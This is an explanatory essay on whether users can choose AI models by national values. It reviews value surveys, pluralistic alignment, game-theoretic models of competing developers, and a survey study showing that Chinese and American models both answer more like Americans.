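# Choosing AI models by national values: whether competition between developers gives users a real choice

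## What choosing a model for its values requires

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, draft documents and give advice. The companies and other bodies that train these models and offer them to users are called developers. Until recently, almost all of the strongest models came from a few American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. People can now also use models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and from European ones such as the French company Mistral. Users ask these models moral and political questions, and many everyday questions with a moral side, such as what to do about a disobedient child or an ageing parent.

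Some people argue that competition between developers addresses the old problem of whose values an AI model should have. They reason that users who can choose an American, a Chinese or a European model can choose the values that come with it, so nobody has to settle on one set for the whole world. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) examines the more general question of when the market for AI models can, on its own, produce models that suit a diverse population of users. The national version is more demanding because nationality has to predict both the model's values and the user's.

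The argument rests on value pluralism, the view that people reasonably hold different and conflicting values, so that no single set belongs in every model. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) places pluralism between absolutism and relativism. Absolutists derive all values from one overarching value, while relativists think that values depend so heavily on culture that there is no right or wrong. Pluralists accept that there are many values that don't reduce to one another, but still think some moral positions are more rational than others, so they need not want the market to offer a model for every value that somebody holds.

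### Where a model's values come from

A model's "values" here means a pattern in its answers, such as whether it tends to call divorce justifiable. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) treats models as reflecting the opinions of the people who helped design them, not as having opinions of their own. Many people are involved in that design, and not all of them live in the developer's country.

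The people who wrote a model's training text are the first to shape its values. According to Johnson and colleagues, over 93% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was in English, at a time when about 5% of people spoke English as their first language. GPT-3 is old, but *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is still in English. A developer in Beijing who wants as much text as possible will therefore train on a lot of English. Developers can also train a new model on the output of an existing one (distillation), and Haslett and colleagues suspect that the new model absorbs the existing model's values along with its skills. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek used GPT models in this way.

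After this first training, people rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model further towards the answers they prefer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this tuning on human feedback fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among people as noise. The tuning usually aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, but this aim is also less neutral than it sounds, because people who agree that a model should avoid harm may still disagree about whether smacking a child is harmful.

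Company policy decides many such cases. Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold*, from January 2024, notes that a company may train its chatbot to respect human life, but someone there still has to decide how it will handle a conversation about abortion. Policies can differ sharply within one country. Elon Musk's xAI designed Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative to other American models. Governments also make demands; China, for example, requires developers to embed socialist values in their models.

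A model's values can also come from its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. These can be very short. In one experiment, Haslett and colleagues used only "You are from China" and an instruction about the answer format. The system prompt is by far the easiest of these sources to change. Changing the others requires fine-tuning, further training that alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Outsiders can also fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, so the values a user encounters may not be the ones the model had when its developer released it.

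The developer's country determines which state's rules bind the company at home, and probably who writes the company's policies. It determines much less about the training text.

### National values and the surveys behind them

"National values" here means the average answers of a country's people to value surveys. Individuals vary widely around these averages.

Researchers usually compare models' values with human answers to the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey of beliefs and moral attitudes. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. Under WVS sampling rules, national teams draw a representative sample of adults, with an effective size of 1,200 in most countries and at least 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as China and the United States. Of the survey's 290 questions,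 19 are especially convenient for testing models because they share one format: respondents rate actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Researchers also use WVS answers to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which has one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *WVS World Values Survey*. A study that uses the seventh wave compares today's models with answers people gave some years ago.

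The second instrument is narrower and more theoretical. In 2023 Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, presented the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 (MFQ-2), which they developed with data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society from which psychologists have drawn most of their subjects.) Respondents rate 36 statements from 1 to 5 according to how well each describes them, six statements for each of six moral concerns:

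- care, about the suffering of others;
- equality, about equal treatment and equal outcomes;
- proportionality, about rewards that match effort and merit;
- loyalty, to one's country or group;
- authority, including respect for elders and tradition;
- purity, which covers chastity and the sanctity of the body.

A person's score on a foundation is the average of the six ratings. A typical loyalty item reads "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country".

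Nations differ on the MFQ-2. UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that purity and loyalty are lowest in WEIRD nations and much higher in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. Before comparing countries, Atari and colleagues checked whether people with the same underlying concern answer the items in the same way wherever they live. They accepted a foundation for comparison if no more than 25% of its item parameters varied between populations. For purity, 39.5% of the item intercepts (roughly, the rating a person gives at a fixed level of concern) varied, and the team advises caution in comparing national averages on it. Loyalty only just passes, at 24.6%. The samples are also small, at about 205 people per country in the 19-nation part of the work, and PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports the researchers'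 caveat that only people educated enough to complete an online survey took part.

The third instrument, OpinionQA, covers only American opinion. Santurkar and colleagues built it from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers given by the American public as a whole and by 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. It can show which American party a model resembles, but not whether a model suits Brazilians.

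Its scoring method is worth spelling out, because it compares whole spreads of answers and not averages. For each question, Santurkar and colleagues take the probability that a model gives to each answer and the share of people who chose it. They number the answers in order and work out the 1-Wasserstein distance W, which is the smallest amount of shifting along the scale that turns one spread into the other. With N possible answers, the score for the question is

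1 − W / (N − 1),

and the overall score is the average over all questions. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal", the first of four options. A model that always gives the second option is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that always gives the last option is three steps away and scores 0.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing spreads in this way. For example, suppose half the people in one country rate divorce 1 and the other half rate it 10, while in another country half rate it 5 and half rate it 6. Both countries average 5.5. A model that answers 5 or 6 matches both averages but agrees with nobody in the first country.

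Real countries are less extreme, but the point still applies. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three large sets of survey data, including WVS data from 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for values that a culture shares. People within a country often disagree. PsyPost reports that on the MFQ-2, conservatives score higher than liberals on loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality, while liberals put more weight on care and equality. Haslett and colleagues warn that the differences they measured between Chinese and American respondents exist only in the aggregate and don't reliably predict what an individual values. So a user who chooses a model because it comes from her country gets, at best, the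 values of the average person there, which she may not like.

### One model for everyone, or many that differ

Researchers who want AI to serve people with conflicting values have mostly tried to make a single model more accommodating. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic, which can be illustrated with the question of whether it is wrong to move an elderly parent into a care home.

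- An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers. It would explain why some people think the move a failure of duty, why others think it the kindest course, and so on.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully reflects a perspective on request. If the user asks for a Confucian view, she gets one.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. If 70% of Koreans think the move wrong, a model of Korean opinion would call it wrong about 70% of the time.

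Presenting a range of reasonable answers requires someone to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a poor choice produces false balance. Steering a model by broad labels can stereotype the people they describe. Matching a population's opinions requires first choosing the population, and that choice is what's in dispute for a product with users all over the world. It also means repeating harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

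Under the third form, "a Chinese model with Chinese values" strictly means a model that gives each answer as often as Chinese people do. More loosely, the phrase could mean a model whose average answers are closer to those of Chinese people than other models' average answers are. Advocates of choice presumably need only the looser meaning, though it gives the user a weaker guarantee.

The other route is to aim for many models that differ. Lu and Van Kleek (2024) defend this in *Model Plurality*, but they don't expect competition alone to achieve it. *Model Plurality* sorts possible interventions into four levels (data, architecture, training method and the wider ecosystem of models) and examines the incentives at each level that now push developers towards sameness. Beyond letting users choose models that match values they already hold, Lu and Van Kleek want conditions in which new values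 can emerge. They worry that similar models will make people's basic categories alike, as well as their opinions. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) raises a similar concern, that an AI system also defines what counts as a harm, a benefit or valid evidence. If that's right, two models could give opposite answers to every survey item and still use the same basic categories, and neither the WVS nor the MFQ-2 would detect this.

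### What has to be true for choice to work

For a user to get her values by choosing a model, four conditions have to hold together.

*Models differ along national lines.* If two American models disagree with each other more than either does with a Chinese one, users gain something from the variety, but they learn nothing from knowing the developer's country. Chinese models also have to be closer to Chinese people, and American models closer to Americans, on the questions that users care about. A model could follow its government's line on a territorial dispute but answer questions about divorce like any other model.

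*Some available model is close to the user's values.* A user in Nairobi who wants a model with Kenyan values may find only American, Chinese and European ones. Johnson and colleagues doubted as early as 2022 that models from these three places would preserve the world's diversity of values. They feared that many voices would be lost if everyone relied on "major global power brokers". *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) suggests that a user without a close match may do as well by consulting several models, each misaligned in its own way, as she would with one perfectly aligned model, provided the developers' aims differ suitably. But this is a case for using several models rather than for choosing one that shares your values.

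*Users can see the difference and give it weight.* Axios observed that often only a model's makers know which values they have tried to put in and how far they have succeeded. Even a well-informed user also weighs price, accuracy and speed, and someone who uses a model to repair spreadsheets may rarely ask it anything that reveals its values. If people do choose by values, different groups should settle on different models, which is called sorting. But sorting alone would prove little, because Chinese and American users might settle on different models for reasons of language or cost, without considering values.

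*Users have access to the model.* Axios expected in 2024 that American systems would be unavailable in China and Chinese systems in America, which would leave the choice between the two mainly to people in other countries. It is already doubtful that any available model is close to those people's values.

### A prompt instead of another model

Even if all four conditions hold, choice among developers might matter less than it seems, because a user could perhaps get the same result with a one-sentence instruction to answer as a person from a named country, a technique called cultural prompting. If this works well, a single American model could serve users in Riyadh, Lagos and Lyon, and its developer's nationality would hardly matter to them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Axios at the start of 2024 that the company was open to adjusting its answers for different users or countries.

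Researchers can test this rival hypothesis by giving a model the same surveys with and without a national identity in the prompt, and checking whether the identity moves its answers towards those of the country's people. To assess users' choice, they also need to compare the prompted foreign model with an unprompted model from home. Santurkar and colleagues, who studied American groups rather than nations, tried three ways of adding an identity to the prompt: an answer to an earlier survey question, a short free-text biography, and an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) builds more detailed characters from cultural variables, gives them the MFQ-2, and places them on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

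The advantage of prompting over choosing a national model is that a prompt can describe the user herself, say a devout socialist from Lyon, while the developer's country can at best represent an average. But the user has to know she can do this and be able to put her values into words, which again raises the problem of seeing the difference. The developer also still decides which instructions the model will follow. Sorensen and colleagues point out that heavy tuning towards one perspective can leave a model that can no longer be steered towards others. A user who runs into that would have to look for another developer after all.

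## Game theory of competing developers

Developers have their own aims, which may include getting their models' users to buy a sponsor's product or vote for a particular party. A user who switches developers may therefore find that none of them shares her values. Natalie Collina and colleagues have used game theory to work out when competition would make these developers serve her anyway. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* deals with one user and several developers, and *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* with many users who want different things. A market of American, Chinese and European developers is one case of what the papers describe, although neither is about nations.

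### One user and several developers

The main example in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* is a doctor who consults medical AI models, each from a drug company. The companies all want patients to get better, but each also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs. The game has four steps.

1. Each developer commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model replies to anything the user might have typed so far. In practice this means training the model, adding safety filters and releasing it.
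2. The user compares the rules and picks the model that will serve her best on average.
3. She talks to that model, learns something about the state of the world (which drug suits this patient, say) and acts.
4. Everyone receives a utility between 0 and 1, which depends on her action and on the true state.

The developers a user rejects also receive utility from her action. A drug company, for example, gains when a doctor prescribes its drug, whichever model she consulted. So these developers compete to influence what the user does, not for subscriptions.

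The user's values enter the game as her utility function, which ranks the possible actions in each state. The model's job is to give her the information she needs to act on those values, and it can fall short by omitting or slanting information. The model doesn't need to share her values, which already departs from the idea that a user should look for a model that shares her country's outlook.

### The convex hull

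The developers' aims must relate to the user's in a certain way for competition to help her. Write u(a, y) for the user's utility when she takes action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for the utility of developer i. The condition is that there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε.

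In words, some weighted average of the developers' aims comes within ε of the user's aims. The constant c doesn't affect anyone's preferences, because it adds the same amount to every outcome.

In a simple example with made-up numbers, a woman has to decide whether to move her mother into a care home. She doesn't know whether her mother needs constant nursing, but the AI models can tell from the medical records. Everyone involved gives keeping the mother at home a utility of 0.5. Two numbers then describe each party's aims, the utility of the move if the mother needs constant nursing and its utility if she doesn't. With the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, each party is a point on a graph.

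The daughter is at (0.7, 0.3), so she wants the move only if her mother needs the nursing. One model comes from a chain of care homes at (1, 0.6), which always prefers the move. The other comes from a home-nursing company at (0.4, 0), which never does. Neither shares her aims, but her point is exactly halfway between theirs, so weights of one half each satisfy the condition with ε = 0.

With more developers, the weighted averages of their aims fill the convex hull of their points, which is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins at those points. If the user's point lies inside the hull, some average matches her exactly. Otherwise, ε measures how far away the best approximation is. If both developers had run care homes, both of their points would have been above and to the right of the daughter's, and no average of the two would have matched hers.

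Real utility functions need one dimension for every combination of action and state, which can mean thousands. The convex hull of ten developers' utility functions has at most nine. Unless the developers' biases happen to cancel, as they do for the daughter, a real user's utility function will almost certainly lie outside the hull, and how well competition serves that user depends on how far outside it lies.

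### Why some developer makes a better offer

In every Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no developer can gain by changing its own rule alone), a user who picks a single model gets at most 2ε less utility than a perfectly aligned developer would have given her. The daughter's case shows why. Suppose her mother is equally likely to need constant nursing or not. The average utilities are then as follows.

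| What the daughter does | Daughter | Care-home chain | Home-nursing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves her mother | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Moves her only if she needs constant nursing | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Never moves her mother | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If both models always recommended the care home, the home-nursing company could release a truthful model. The daughter would switch to it because it would raise her utility from 0.50 to 0.60, and the company's utility would rise from 0.20 to 0.45. If both models always recommended staying at home, the care-home chain would gain by releasing a truthful model. In every row, the daughter's utility is the average of the developers' utilities, so any change that helps her must help at least one developer, and that developer has a reason to make it. When the average matches her utility only to within ε, it can be off by ε both before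 and after the change, which gives the 2ε.

In equilibrium, a company that would rather a user never used a care home may be the one that advises her well. The developers' aims must differ, but their models need not, since the rejected developers can copy the winning model without disturbing the equilibrium. If this theory is right, a user in Nairobi could get good service without any Kenyan developer, but she would learn nothing about a model's behaviour from its nationality. Nor would similar models, or users who don't choose models by country, show that competition has failed.

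*Emergent Alignment via Competition* checks the result by computing equilibria in small artificial markets with up to six developers. The user's utility never fell below the bound and was usually above it. In most of these markets, adding a second developer was enough to raise it significantly.

### Many users with different aims

One developer usually serves many people, and what it does for one of them may conflict with what it wants from another. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* therefore distinguishes two games. In the personalised game each developer can commit to a different conversation rule for each user, as a chatbot with accounts and memory can. In the anonymous game each developer has to offer everyone the same rule. The paper's examples of anonymous models are open-weight models and models that users reach without an account. (Other people can alter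 an open-weight model after its release, which the game leaves out.)

The first condition on developers' aims, Weak Market Alignment, has two parts. Let Fⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) stand for how much developer j likes what user i does in state y. Then, with no negative weights,

- developer j's utility is within ε_P of Σᵢ λⱼᵢFⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) + cⱼ;
- user i's utility is within ε_U of Σⱼ wⱼᵢFⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) + cᵢ.

In the first line, a developer's aims split into a separate aim for each user, and λⱼᵢ is the importance it gives to that user. The second line applies the convex-hull condition to one user at a time. This condition could hold in a market where each company wants people to buy its own product and cares more about some customers than others.

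Strong Market Alignment asks more of the developers. Here developer j's utility has to be within ε of

Σᵢ λⱼᵢuᵢ(aᵢ, y) + cⱼ,

where uᵢ is user i's own utility. Such a developer may favour some users over others, but it never wants any of them to do badly. Every user must also count for something with at least one developer. A market that meets the strong condition always meets the weak one, but not the other way round.

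Theorem 3.1 of the paper concerns the personalised game and needs only the weak condition. The proof is similar to the argument in the daughter's case. Suppose some user is badly served. Any developer could offer her, and only her, the rule that a perfectly aligned developer would use. She would accept, and nothing would change for the other users, because they never see her rule. Since her utility is a weighted sum of what the developers want from her, at least one of them must gain by making the offer, so there can't be an equilibrium in which she is badly served. Only some of the developers need to meet the condition, and the result still holds if others with arbitrary aims enter the market.

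The guarantee has two limits that matter for users in small countries. A user's utility can fall short of the benchmark by as much as 2ε_U + 2ε_Pμᵢ, where μᵢ is the sum of wⱼᵢ/λⱼᵢ over the developers whose aims make up her utility. If those developers give her little importance, λⱼᵢ is small and μᵢ is large, so even a slight error in the first line of the condition can make the guarantee worthless. The benchmark also counts only information that all of those developers share. If only one developer has good data on Kenyan law, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a Kenyan user will benefit from it.

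### A market in which everyone stays silent

Without personalisation, the weak condition is not enough. The paper proves this (Theorem 4.1) by constructing a market in which developers tell users nothing. The example is simple enough to work through with numbers.

There are two developers and two users. Only one of ten treatments for a disease works. Each is equally likely to be the one, and the developers know which it is. Each user can choose a treatment or do nothing. The right treatment is worth 0.9 to her, doing nothing is worth 0.1, and a wrong treatment is worth 0. A random guess is worth 0.9/10 = 0.09 on average, so a user with no information about which treatment works will choose to do nothing.

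Each developer wants one user to be cured and, twice as strongly, wants the other to do nothing:

- developer 1 earns 1/3 if user 1 picks the right treatment, plus 2/3 if user 2 does nothing;
- developer 2 earns 1/3 if user 2 picks the right treatment, plus 2/3 if user 1 does nothing.

The example could describe two rival states that each want their own citizens well informed and the other's uninformed, though the paper doesn't present it that way. The market satisfies Weak Market Alignment exactly. User 1's utility, for instance, is 0.9 times developer 1's utility from her plus 0.1 times developer 2's. The market fails Strong Market Alignment because each developer prefers that one of the users go without the cure.

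If both developers stay silent, both users do nothing and each developer earns 2/3. If developer 1 instead releases an anonymous model that reveals the right treatment, both users will use it, because they want the same thing and see the same rule. Developer 1 gets 1/3 for user 1 but loses the 2/3 for user 2, so its earnings fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Hinting doesn't help either, because if the hints lead each user to choose a treatment with probability p, developer 1 earns at most 2/3 − p/3. Neither developer gains by speaking, so silence is an equilibrium, and each user gets 0.1 instead of the 0.9 she could have had.

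Both developers revealing everything is also an equilibrium, because neither can undo this by going silent alone. Users then get 0.9, but each developer earns 1/3 instead of 2/3, so both have reason to prefer silence.

Personalisation gives each developer a reason to stop withholding information from every user. Developer 1 can now tell user 1 the right treatment and tell user 2 nothing, which earns it 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. Developer 2 has the same incentive to inform only user 2. When both do this, each user is informed and gets 0.9, while each developer earns 1/3. Neither can gain by going back, because a developer that stopped informing its favoured user would earn nothing. The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and users benefit from it. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* compares this with a 1988 result by the economists Thisse and Vives that competition drives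 prices down to cost when firms can charge each customer a different price.

Under the strong condition, anonymous models can serve everyone too. If a developer's model can reveal all it knows, the developer will want it to, because the developer wants users to do well and informed users do better. If the conversation is too short for that, the developer can have the model ask the user who she is in the first exchange and then follow the rule that suits her. She has no reason to lie, since the rule written for her is the best one available to her. This restores personalisation through the conversation, much as a user might by describing herself in a prompt, but it works only if the developer wants to cooperate.

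New users can make existing users worse off in an anonymous market, even one that works well. In the paper's example, a developer tells its only user the result of a coin toss, which gives her a utility of 1. Then a second user arrives whom the developer wants to keep ignorant. It can't inform one without the other, so it tells neither, and the first user's utility drops to 2/3. With personalised models, the original users keep their guarantee whoever else arrives. On this account, a developer that expands into a new country could have reason to make an anonymous model worse for its existing users.

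### The test on OpinionQA

Whether real markets meet these conditions is an empirical question. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* tests them on OpinionQA. The groups in that dataset are all American, so the test covers differences in ideology, religion, income and other traits within one country, not differences in national values.

Demographic groups represent users, and models represent developers. A group's utility from an answer is the share of its members who chose it, and a developer's utility is the probability its model gives to that answer, averaged over the groups. The team used two survey waves, one from 2017 on gender and health and one from 2021 on the economy and democracy. For the weak condition, they looked for the non-negative weights on the models that best reproduce each group's answers. For the strong condition, they tried to reproduce each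 model's answers from those of the groups.

The weak condition held fairly well, and the fit improved as more models joined the market. The hardest ideological group to match was always the "very conservative" respondents. The hardest religious group was Protestants in the 2017 wave and agnostics in the 2021 wave, and the hardest income group in 2021 was people earning $100,000 or more. Errors for the hardest groups were 5–20% above the average for their category. Some small groups, including Mormons and Jews, depended heavily on a few models, so they would presumably suffer most if one of those models left the market.

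Errors for the strong condition were roughly 40% larger, although the two errors aren't quite comparable, since one comes from fitting groups and the other from fitting models. A second problem is that a single developer may give some group very little weight. The guarantee for anonymous models allows a shortfall of 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight that any developer gives the group. With the best single developer, 1/λ for the worst-off group was about 7–10 for ideology and 20–30 for religion. When 1/λ is 10, even an ε of 0.02 allows a shortfall of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee offers little protection. Adding one or two developers reduced 1/λ sharply, although for religion it settled only with four or five developers.

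These results support the theory less than they seem to. Adding a model to a fit of this kind can't increase the error on the data used for fitting, so a falling error proves little by itself. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* is more convincing here because it fits the weights on some questions and tests them on others. It uses nine models and, for each of four survey panels, 50 randomly chosen respondents. The best weighted combination of models still matched people better than the best single model did. But the theorems depend on the largest error over all questions and answers, whereas both tests report an average error, which can be much smaller.

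The tests also treat a model's survey answers as its developer's aims. A company whose model gives middle-of-the-road answers about abortion may still care a great deal about what its users buy. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the models in OpinionQA weren't competing for users. The tests therefore address only the theorems' conditions, and don't show whether developers would behave as the theorems predict if those conditions held.

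### How much the proofs assume

The user in these games knows how every model will behave and chooses perfectly. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* defends this assumption on the grounds that training a model is slow and expensive, so a released model stays the same long enough for users to try it out. That is reasonable for a hospital that tests several models before signing a contract, but less so for someone who wants to know which way each model leans politically. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the same political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models switched order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, though some of those pairs were close together to begin with. A Spanish speaker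 who chose a model based on an English-language audit could easily get the opposite of what she wanted.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also point out that regulators and researchers examine models' political answers almost entirely in English, which gives developers more reason to take care with their English answers. Speakers of other languages "cannot switch away from, or protest, a difference they cannot see". This problem is partly avoided in the games, because a Spanish speaker only has to compare the developers' offers in Spanish and doesn't need to know what English speakers get. But if all developers neglect Spanish in the same way, she can't detect the neglect by comparing them.

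*Emergent Alignment via Competition* includes a version of its result for a fallible user, who picks better actions more often than worse ones but doesn't always pick the best. She must consult every developer and report her beliefs honestly at each turn. To guarantee that she estimates the value of two possible actions to within 0.1, with a 5% risk of failure, the proof's formulas require a conversation of about 120 trillion rounds. Real conversations may need far fewer, but the proof doesn't establish that. Neither paper has a version in which a fallible user picks just one model.

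In both papers, users lose nothing by switching. If a user instead loses s by switching, she will ignore any offer that is better for her by less than s. The proof for one user then shows only that her shortfall is at most the larger of 2ε and s. People who have a long history with one chatbot may have a large s, and the memory that makes personalisation possible probably increases it.

The user also chooses one model for everything she does. Suppose moral and political questions account for 5% of her total utility, and ε is 0.03. The guarantee allows a shortfall of 0.06, so it can hold in a market where she gets the worst possible answers to all those questions but excellent help with other tasks, such as spreadsheets.

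The developers' aims have to be diverse as well. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives a reason to expect this even if all developers try to build the same aligned model. Each will make different errors, and the errors will average out. But even with only two actions and two states, the paper's formula guarantees an average within 0.1 of the user's utility, with 95% confidence, only once there are 254 developers. A more serious problem is that the errors must be independent, and developers who train on the same English text or on each other's output will share errors that averaging cannot remove. The paper's own experiment with film ratings may show the same problem. The team prompted a language model in 100 different ways to rate films like an average viewer, and the simple average of the 100 sets of ratings was further from real viewers' ratings than the best single set was. A carefully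 weighted combination cut the squared error by about 75% relative to the best set. If models from different countries cluster near American survey answers, as tests of Chinese and American models suggest, users far from that cluster may lie outside the hull no matter how many developers there are.

Finally, developers have to anticipate one another. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* illustrates this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Her utility is exactly the sum of theirs, so the lawyers' aims are as diverse as they need to be. But if each lawyer prepares the case as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway on the evidence she started with. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to win acquittals for all the innocent and half the guilty. The judge's utility then averages 5/3, the same as if she had heard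 from neither lawyer, while full information would give her 2. Users could likewise gain nothing from a market of varied developers who ignore their rivals.

### Slant from readers and slant from owners

Economists have studied a similar market, newspapers, for much longer. Levy Yeyati and colleagues divide this work by where political slant comes from. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's (2005) model, slant comes from readers, who prefer news that fits their beliefs. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) found that American newspapers' slant follows their readers' preferences, while ownership explains little of the difference between papers. Other economists trace slant to the supply side. Baron (2006) attributes it to the incentives of the people who produce the news, and Besley and Prat (2006) to outside interests that capture media outlets.

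The games of competing developers are supply-side explanations, since slant in them comes from what developers want users to do. The cause of slant matters to someone choosing among national models. If owners cause it, the developer's country could be informative, because the owner answers to that country's laws and politics. If users cause it, a model's values should follow theirs, and an American developer with many Indian customers would have reason to adapt to them. The developer's nationality would then be a better guide to where its customers used to be than to its model's values. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the size of the shift between languages varied between developers, but their data can't separate the two causes. Differences in training text could also produce this pattern.

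The two literatures also make different assumptions about what users want. In the games, the user's utility depends only on her action and the true state, so she gains nothing from hearing that she is right, whereas Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers value being told so. Suppose the daughter has already decided to move her mother and wants a model that agrees with her. She will choose one that always recommends the move and average 0.50, when an honest model would have given her 0.60. Competition for users like her gives people models that share their opinions, as advocates of choice promised, but makes some of their decisions worse by their own standards. It could also change the models over time, which researchers have simulated by letting users choose among models that learn from their feedback.

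A newspaper's slant has to suit its whole readership because everyone gets much the same edition, but a chatbot with memory can agree with each user separately. If demand drives slant in AI models too, a socialist in Lyon and her conservative neighbour could get different answers from the same French model. Governments can also put more pressure on developers than users can. China's requirement that models embed socialist values applies regardless of what Chinese users prefer, so it would preserve some owner-side slant even in a market that otherwise followed customers' preferences.

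## Survey tests of Chinese and American models

Chinese models should answer value surveys more like Chinese people than American models do if China's rules for developers shape how Chinese models answer moral questions, or if developers adapt to the customers they know best. In December 2025, Haslett and colleagues tested this by giving two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models and comparing the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like the American people than the Chinese people.

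### Twenty models and two surveys

The American models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and the Chinese ones from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot. Each model rated the 36 statements of the MFQ-2 and the 19 WVS items on whether an action is justifiable. The team gave both surveys in English and Chinese, and the system prompt gave the model a Chinese identity, an American identity or no nationality. Each model took each survey 20 times in each of the six combinations of language and identity, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The team then averaged the 20 answers to each item.

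The human answers to the MFQ-2 came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants, and those to the WVS from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. The team left out most of the WVS, partly because the survey has no Chinese answers to some questions, including those about security and political regimes. So the study covers sex, family and honesty much better than politics, where one would expect Chinese rules to have the most effect. Other researchers have tested political topics with open-ended questions.

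### How the comparison works

Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, which can make two people with different priorities look alike. To remove this habit, Haslett and colleagues standardised the ratings of each person and each model, by subtracting the rater's own average and dividing by the rater's own spread. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each model and each person. If mᵢ is the model's standardised rating of item i and pᵢ is the person's, the similarity is

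Σ mᵢpᵢ / (√Σmᵢ² × √Σpᵢ²).

It equals 1 when the two have exactly the same priorities, 0 when their priorities are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a survey has only three items. A model rates care 5, loyalty 3 and authority 1. Its average is 3, so its centred ratings are 2, 0 and −2. (Dividing by the spread doesn't affect the cosine, so the example leaves it out.)

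- Person A rates the items 3, 5 and 4, which become −1, 1 and 0. Her similarity to the model is −2/4, or −0.5.
- Person B rates them 5, 4 and 3, which become 1, 0 and −1. Her similarity is 4/4, or 1.

Person B gets a perfect score even though she gave authority a 3 and the model gave it a 1. The measure compares the priorities of people and models, not how strict they are overall. If people in one country rated each of the 19 actions less justifiable by the same amount than people in another country did, the measure would treat the two countries as identical.

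### Closer to Americans, wherever the developer is

On the WVS, the models' average similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones, a difference of only 0.03. On the MFQ-2, the gap was about 0.18, and the team detected no difference between Chinese and American models. Both gaps appeared even though the team compared Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese.

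For a user choosing a model, the small difference between Chinese and American models matters more than the strong resemblance of models in general to Americans, which she can't change. A Chinese user who picks a Chinese model would get one that is only slightly closer to typical Chinese views on the WVS questions and, as far as the team could tell, no closer on the MFQ-2.

In a second analysis, the team included the conditions in which the prompt gave the model a nationality. They estimated how much more similar a model is to a respondent when the model's language, assigned identity or developer matches the respondent's country.

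| What matches the respondent's country | Gain on the MFQ-2 | Gain on the WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the survey | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Identity in the system prompt | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Developer's country | 0.004 | 0.008 |

A matching national identity in the prompt, which takes one short sentence, had three to five times the effect of a developer from the matching country. The identity effect seems to compare a matching nationality with the opposite one, so adding a Chinese identity to a prompt that had none would probably make less difference. Even half the identity effect would still be larger than the effect of the developer's country.

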